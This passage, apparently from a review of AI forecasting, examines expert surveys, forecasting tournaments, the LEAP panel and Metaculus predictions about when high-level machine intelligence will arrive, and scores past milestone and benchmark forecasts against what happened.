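Later teams instead invited everyone who had recently published at major AI conferences. AI Impacts ran the first of these surveys, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a similar population, which also went back to the people who had answered in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which covered six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but published them only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below for that round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's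 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey year | Invited | Replies | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 549 | 170 (31%) | Most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2,652 | 524 (20%), of which 296 used | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
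| 2022 | 4,271 | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 2059 (later revised to 2060) |
| 2023 | About 18,500 | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 used | As in 2016 | 2042 |

The 2040 and 2061 forecasts at the top of the table use different definitions, so the later date does not show that researchers became more pessimistic. The 2040 forecast is for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. This is much easier to achieve than the 2061 standard of doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker. The AI Impacts definition, used for the 2061 forecast, also excludes tasks where being human is part of the requirement, such as jury service, and is met when machines *could* do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

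The response rate has fallen with every survey. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. The survey teams have checked for such problems and found fairly little. In 2019, respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities, but Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. These checks cover traits such as employer and citation record, so they can't show whether people who expect AI soon are more likely to respond.

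The 2024 survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. These researchers are the most likely to have seen the newest systems first.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, a forecast we can already judge informally. Of the respondents, 48% chose cognitive science, 42% chose integrated cognitive architectures, and 42% chose algorithms taken from neuroscience. Artificial neural networks, on which today's leading systems are built, came fourth with 40%. Respondents could choose several approaches, so this wasn't a large error, but most of them left out neural networks.

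### How individual answers become one curve

A 50% date such as "2047" is not simply the middle answer. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves that starts at zero and rises towards 100%) to each person's three answers, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is person *i*'s fitted probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, the group's curve is the average at each date:

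*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ*Fᵢ*(*t*)

The reported year is the one in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

Suppose three people's forecasts reach 50% after 10, 20 and 200 years, so the median is 20 years. At year 20, their fitted curves might give probabilities of 85%, 50% and 3%. These average 46%, so the group's average reaches 50% a little after year 20. If the third person had said 2,000 years instead, the 3% would drop to about zero and the group's date would hardly change, but the mean of the three answers would rise from 77 years to 677. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and the mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, compared with a median of 2040.

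Zhang and colleagues instead combined the gamma curves by taking the median shape and the median scale, the two numbers that define each curve, across all respondents. They preferred this method partly because outliers affect it less. Applied to the 2016 answers, it gives a 50% date of 2058, only three years earlier than the other method's 2061.

Neither method allows for people who think HLMI may never arrive, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%. Müller and Bostrom's survey included a "never" box, which seven people ticked for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date. The published medians exclude those answers.

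A single year also hides how uncertain the group is. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts recommended giving two points on the probability curve instead. It combined the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations, and summarized the forecast as a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### How the date moved

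In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. It moved to 2047 about a year later, and to 2042 by December 2024.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change in the sample probably doesn't explain the 13-year shift, since Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinions. The later five-year shift is harder to judge, because the reply rate fell from 15% to 10% and those who answered may have differed in unmeasured ways.

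The forecasts for the milestones changed much less. Of the 32 narrower tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was only one year. It seems odd that researchers would move their HLMI forecast 13 years earlier while barely changing their forecasts for the steps towards it.

Part of the explanation may be that the distant part of the curve is nearly flat, so a modest change of opinion can move the median year a long way. In 2023 the group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, a rise of about two percentage points a year. If everyone had added ten points to their probabilities, the 50% date would have come forward by roughly five years. For the automation of all occupations, the group gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, a rise of about half a point a year, so adding ten points would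 have brought the date forward by about twenty years.

Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of 49 researchers who responded to comparable questions in both 2016 and 2019. The group's combined 50% date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could easily be chance. But over the same three years, researchers as a whole gave earlier dates for several near-term milestones. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while the 2019 respondents expected it by 2034.

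### Framing effects

The wording of the question changes the answers more than eight years of AI progress did. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the number of years until an event reaches a given probability ("in how many years do you expect a 50% chance?") and the other half for the probability within a given number of years ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). A person with a settled view should produce the same curve of probability over time either way.

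In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that asking for years produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for probabilities. But even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 37 years for both framings combined in 2022, so the wording can't account for the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

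The other framing effect is larger still. Some respondents answer a question about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the group gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than its date for machines doing every task. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, and 56 in 2024, when the two dates were 2042 and 2098.

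It is hard to see how both dates could be right, because if occupations are made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap but suggested possible causes. The occupation question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may remind people of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task". Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when machines *will* replace workers, although the occupation question asks only when they could.

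Nobody can say yet which date deserves more trust, so "researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s" and "researchers expect it in the next century" are both defensible summaries of the 2023 survey. The disagreement does not seem obvious to the respondents. Only 10% said they differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 questionnaire listed 32 narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) checked them in February 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He used only the answers from people who were given fixed probabilities, and took the median number of years they gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each task being achieved.

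The survey had called a task "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year. To allow for that year, Levermore compared what laboratories had publicly achieved 6.5 years after the survey with what researchers had expected to be feasible after 5.5 years. He rounded each probability down to the nearest of the three levels, so a task with a 10% chance at 3 years and 50% at 10 years counted as 10%. Tasks that had not yet reached 10% also counted as 10%.

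His published table gives these totals:

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score is (6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01)/32 = 0.21. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be done by then, and he judged that ten were, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He also calculated that the score would have worsened to about 0.26 if every forecast date had been 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times nearer. He concluded that the researchers had done "a fairly good job".

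The researchers judged the overall pace well, which is some evidence against the idea that enthusiasm makes them expect everything too soon, at least over a few years. But their forecasts were not much help in predicting which tasks would be done. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would have matched their score of 0.21. Nobody knew that share in advance, but any single figure between 25% and 40% would have scored 0.22 at worst. Drawing straight lines between each task's three points also gives the researchers about 0.22, so the rounding does not explain their result.

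Levermore was more positive and saw slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. When he shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score was 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles of his rounded probabilities is about 0.27. The researchers therefore had some sense of the order, but their overconfidence about games and robots worsened their score about as much as their other forecasts improved it.

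With only 32 tasks, the score is sensitive to individual verdicts. If a task counted as a 10% forecast changes from "not achieved" to "achieved", the score rises by 0.8/32, or 0.025. Levermore's first version gave 0.19. He then revised his verdicts on two tasks, playing the strategy game StarCraft II and explaining one's moves in a computer game. The StarCraft revision didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the whole change came from the second task.

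The most disputed verdict was on whether AI could write an essay for a high-school history class that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore marked this as not achieved. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, one reader pointed to reports of students getting good marks with ChatGPT. Levermore replied that he could find no clear case of a fully machine-written essay earning high marks. A reader sent one such essay to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9. Counting the essay as achieved would raise the researchers' score to about 0.24, because they had not expected it so soon.

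### Which forecasts were too early and which too late

The 50% date has now passed for 28 of the 32 tasks in Levermore's list. Fifteen of those dates fell in mid-2026, exactly ten years after the survey, and six of those fifteen tasks were done more than three years early. Levermore judged the tasks only up to February 2023, but later events settle a few more cases and complicate others. The 2016 dates below are his median number of years added to mid-2016, and the 2023 dates come from Grace and colleagues.

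| Task | Asked in | 50% date | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2019 | 2019 | On time |
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best people | 2016 | 2020 | Not done by February 2023 | Too early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2016 | Late 2021 | Not done by February 2023 | Too early |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2016 | 2023 | Probably March 2023 | On time |
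| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2026 | Done by February 2023 | Too late |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2016 | 2026 | Done by February 2023 | Too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2051 | Reported in November 2025 | Much too late |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2023 | 2045 | Claimed in October 2026 | Open |

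The early misses were mostly in games and robotics. The median researcher was 90% sure that a program would beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds by mid-2022, but Levermore found no sign of this more than six months later. Folding laundry was also overdue. Robot companies have since shown machines folding clothes, but a demonstration counts only if the robot is as quick and neat as a shop employee. The 2023 respondents still gave robots at least a 50% chance of meeting that standard within ten years.

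Laboratories may have missed some forecast dates for games because they lacked interest rather than ability. One task was to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played. Researchers gave it a 50% chance by about the end of 2024. Once programs could beat every human at Go, laboratories had little reason to try again with less practice. The forecast was about what a well-funded laboratory could do within a year, so a lack of attempts does not prove it wrong.

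The forecasts that proved too late were mostly in language, code and mathematics. Researchers had given a 50% chance that a machine would write good simple Python code by 2026, and one did so at least three years earlier. The forecast for the history essay was closer. Levermore later wrote that he thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, met the standard, though he had not examined it in depth. If he was right, a machine could do the task within months of its 50% date.

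The largest clear miss was the forecast for the Putnam, a very hard annual mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. The 2016 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of matching its best entrants by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The score is the company's own report, and the model used a great deal of computing time, but the task as worded sets no limit on computing. That puts the forecast about 26 years too late. By 2023 researchers had already moved their date to within ten years.

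In 2023 the surveyed researchers still thought original mathematics was far off. They gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for top journals by 2045, and of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. In October 2026 OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. A month earlier, OpenAI had made a claim based on the same model's work about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the prize problems. OpenAI says that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Even when a computer check shows that a proof is correct, a journal must still decide whether the theorem is worth publishing. If mathematicians judge even a few of the manuscripts fit for top journals, the 2045 forecast will have been nearly twenty years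 too late.

Such misses may occur partly because abilities do not improve evenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where language models improved abruptly once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in performance at addition would have predicted too late a date, with no obvious reason to doubt it. The report notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

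### Milestones whose wording leaves the verdict open

For several tasks, the accuracy of the forecast depends on how strictly one reads the question. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the StarCraft program had to beat the best human players at least half the time using a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar program reached the top league of StarCraft II players, above 99.8% of ranked opponents. But it received information about the game directly from the software instead of watching the screen, and reaching the top league does not mean beating the best players. The researchers had forecast 2021, which was two years too pessimistic if AlphaStar's result counts and too optimistic if it does not.

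Poker has a similar problem, though Levermore counted it as done. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It never entered the World Series of Poker, where thousands of people play at larger tables and much of the result depends on luck, so whether it plays "well enough to win" is a judgement about its skill.

Forecasts about popular culture are harder to check. In 2016, researchers saw a 50% chance that by 2026 AI would be able to write a song that could reach the US top forty. A chart hit would prove the task feasible, but the absence of one would prove very little, because a song's success also depends on promotion, the singer's fame, and whether listeners object to AI. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new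 work. The verdict may depend on whether the listeners are casual fans or people who know every album.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system would be able to download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that can propose and test improvements to itself without a person approving each one. This makes the forecast look reasonable but doesn't settle it, because the system rewrites the program around a language model and leaves the model itself unchanged.

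HLMI may be just as hard to resolve. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of those who answered, 22% said AGI already existed, and 4% said it could never be built. The poll is small, and its definition is less demanding than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, which covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. Even so, the respondents disagreed about whether AGI already existed, though they were all considering the same systems.

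## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms reward accuracy with money or a public ranking, whereas AI Impacts' surveys did not reward researchers for accurate answers. Tournaments and platforms also publish the rule for deciding each question's outcome before anyone answers it. Many of their AI questions are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare systems, because a score on a given day is easy to check.

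### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform whose forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Some 60 to 70 people forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests robustness, or how well a system classifies images altered to fool it.

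| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been sound and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But the results probably weren't independent. MATH and MMLU both test language models, which improved a great deal that year, so a single surprise may explain both misses.

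The MATH result was the larger surprise. The best system had scored 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva model passed 50% three years earlier. Google published the result on the day the 2022 question closed, so a one-day delay would have moved it into the following year's results.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The group used a tool without that limit, and it gave about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years later.

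*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the first-year result as a failure by both AI experts and superforecasters, who are people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments. This overstates the evidence about experts, because Steinhardt had no registered expert forecasts for 2022 and relied on conversations with colleagues and his own expectations. He had found even the 2025 forecast for MATH surprisingly high.

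Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. When the second set of questions closed in June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so neither result surprised him (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, which Steinhardt had already called too low.

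He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons, which is useful because a forecaster with only two resolved questions could easily do well by luck. He had expected MATH scores to rise through better training data, larger models and better methods for step-by-step reasoning, and most of these did contribute. He had forgotten that later models would also be trained on more data.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

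The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They discussed their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. The organisers could not check forecasts about distant years such as 2100 before awarding prizes, so for the long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

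By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. (QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages of text.)

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
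| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. How strongly this favours the experts' view depends on how closely the outcomes are related. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, and the results would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1, which is probably more accurate.

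Experts had an advantage on AI, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Those rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

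The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or specialists may generally expect more from their own field and AI happened to be one where higher forecasts were more accurate. The four AI questions are linked and too few to distinguish between these explanations.

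### What the tournament showed about long-range forecasts

XPT participants also forecast when the public would first know of a single AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert said 2046, though only nine AI experts answered. Participants also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 9% among the five AI experts who answered.

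The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy did not show whose long-range views to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The two could still be related, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill and most of them weren't about AI.

Some of the long-range answers also contradicted each other. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compared the tournament with a survey of participants taken afterwards. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within fifty years, or by 2072. The median expert gave a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 10% chance by 2100, even though a later deadline cannot make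 an event less likely. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, so participants may have answered it less carefully than the tournament. Still, even after months of forecasting, they did not seem to have a consistent set of probabilities in mind.

### LEAP, a continuing panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel will run for three years and regularly put questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors, and 76 people from industry. Because LEAP returns to the same panel, a shift in its median is much less likely to come from a change in who replied than a shift in the AI Impacts surveys, which draw a new sample each time.

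Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the experts' uncertainty into two parts. If expert *i* gives a distribution with mean *μᵢ* and variance *σᵢ²*, the variance of the whole group's combined distribution is

total variance = average of *σᵢ²* + variance of the *μᵢ*

The first term is each person's own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between people. Across all the questions, each accounted for roughly half of the total, so someone who consults a single expert misses about half of the uncertainty, even if that expert is honest about their doubts.

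Most LEAP forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' public warnings about imminent superintelligence. There are early signs that they were too cautious, at least about benchmarks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

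The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, and it covers the prize problem, this question will resolve "yes" about fourteen years before its deadline. A forecast of 60% would then earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The score would not reflect how early the event came, because it depends only on the probability given for the final deadline.

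LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, included forecasts of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Forecasts of this measure have become outdated quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reported that by early March, their mid-January prediction of the year's time horizon already looked clearly too low. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Unless METR builds a longer test, it would therefore be hard to tell whether a LEAP forecast of 20 hours or one of 60 hours was more accurate.

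The same wave also covered AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these years are conditional, someone who held both median expert views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach 50% only at a later date.

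In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the AI experts', but in LEAP it was three years earlier. The two studies used different definitions and different people, so these gaps are not directly comparable. The LEAP result is still a reason not to assume that superforecasters always expect AI later than specialists do.

### The misread question

LEAP's best-known question describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that changes much less. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

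Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised how the question made respondents choose between the three scenarios. The closest scenario can still be a poor match for a respondent's view. For example, someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes would have to choose that scenario.

A second problem was more serious. The question had asked what share of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI, not how probable each scenario was. The two can be very different. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will nevertheless call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 23%, but the first expert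 sees no chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid".

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the question, which was long and complicated and did not remind them what it was asking. One forecaster did misdescribe it in the online discussion, as did the institute in its own report. The institute corrected the wording but said its main findings were unaffected. It had chosen the design so that it could score the answers in 2030, when it will be easier to establish how a panel voted than whether progress was "rapid". This is a reasonable aim, but the 23% should not be used as the experts' probability of rapid progress. titotal suggested asking for that probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.

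Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had a different complaint about how the institute presented its results. In the fifth wave, the institute had asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company objected that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound "bullish" about this and dropped the full report's qualifications. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, but its objection could still be right.

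### Metaculus's record and its moving dates

Metaculus combines the forecasts of anyone who signs up. In a talk summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus reported on a tournament of 100 AI questions that ran from December 2018 to December 2019 and drew 2,700 predictions. The average Brier score on the questions resolved by then was 0.146, much better than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%.

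That comparison sets an easy standard. If 18% of the resolved questions had come out "yes", someone who forecast 18% for every question would also have scored about 0.146. Goldhaber's summary gives neither the share that came out "yes" nor the number of questions resolved, so we cannot tell from the score how much the forecasters knew about AI in particular.

Open Philanthropy commissioned another set of Metaculus questions in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Questions with near deadlines are overrepresented in that sample because they resolve first, and forecasters should do best on them. Steinhardt's contest adds two more results in Metaculus's favour, for MATH and MMLU in 2023.

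Metaculus's two most quoted forecasts, both still unresolved, are for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", which has a stricter definition that includes robotic abilities. The median for weakly general AI was 2028 in October 2022 and August 2028 on Metaculus's list of AGI questions for 26 July 2026. Over the same period, the median for the first general AI system moved from 2040 to October 2032.

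Forecasts on the harder question did not move steadily. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2020 the forecasters expected AGI to be about fifty years away. By February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, but both dates were two years later than in February 2025. By July 2026 the median had moved a few months earlier.

Movement like this is a weak test of the earlier forecasts. People who use their evidence well should not be able to predict which way their own forecast will move next, because they would already have adjusted it. Repeated movement in one direction therefore suggests that the 2020 forecasters gave too little weight to fast progress, but it could also be a sound response to one large surprise, the success of language models. The newer forecast isn't necessarily better, since nobody yet knows when the event will happen.

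### Forecasts for 2025 and the AI 2027 scenario

In a more recent survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents were not typical, as half expected HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would end extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

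| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
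| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The forecast that was too high, for SWE-bench Verified, may have missed partly because of faulty tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (September 2026) describes a later OpenAI audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which found that at least 59% of those 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A capable system that had not seen the answers could therefore score no higher than about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

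Three further questions were about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, giving these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. Some respondents had not expected a chatbot to give novices useful help with such weapons. Others thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk.

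Many people in this group took seriously AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI systems automate AI research, which makes AI improve much faster and leads people to hand over more and more power. A scenario follows only one path, so its dates need not be its authors' median forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, the related forecast gave roughly a 25% chance that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, at one point had a median of around 2031 for AGI.

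The AI 2027 team later graded its scenario against events and judged that progress was slower than the scenario had predicted. That verdict counts against the team's own forecast, so there is less reason to worry that it graded itself generously, as Kurzweil did. It is harder to tell what the lag means for later dates. If events moved at a constant 80% of the scenario's pace, something due after two years would be six months late, and something due after four years would be a year late. But the later steps in AI 2027 depend on AI speeding up research. A small early lag could delay that speed-up and make everything after it much later, or the speed-up could arrive anyway and close the gap. The first year's results aren't enough to tell which will happen.

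### Whether the errors lean one way

People often say that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly it will change the world. The first claim has decent support. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and the Olympiad result surprised both XPT groups. The institute sees the same tendency among LEAP's experts. But forecasters don't always underestimate progress. Steinhardt's contestants expected too much progress on image robustness, and he slightly overestimated MATH in 2023. The AI Digest respondents, who expected very fast progress in general, did not underestimate progress on most benchmarks.

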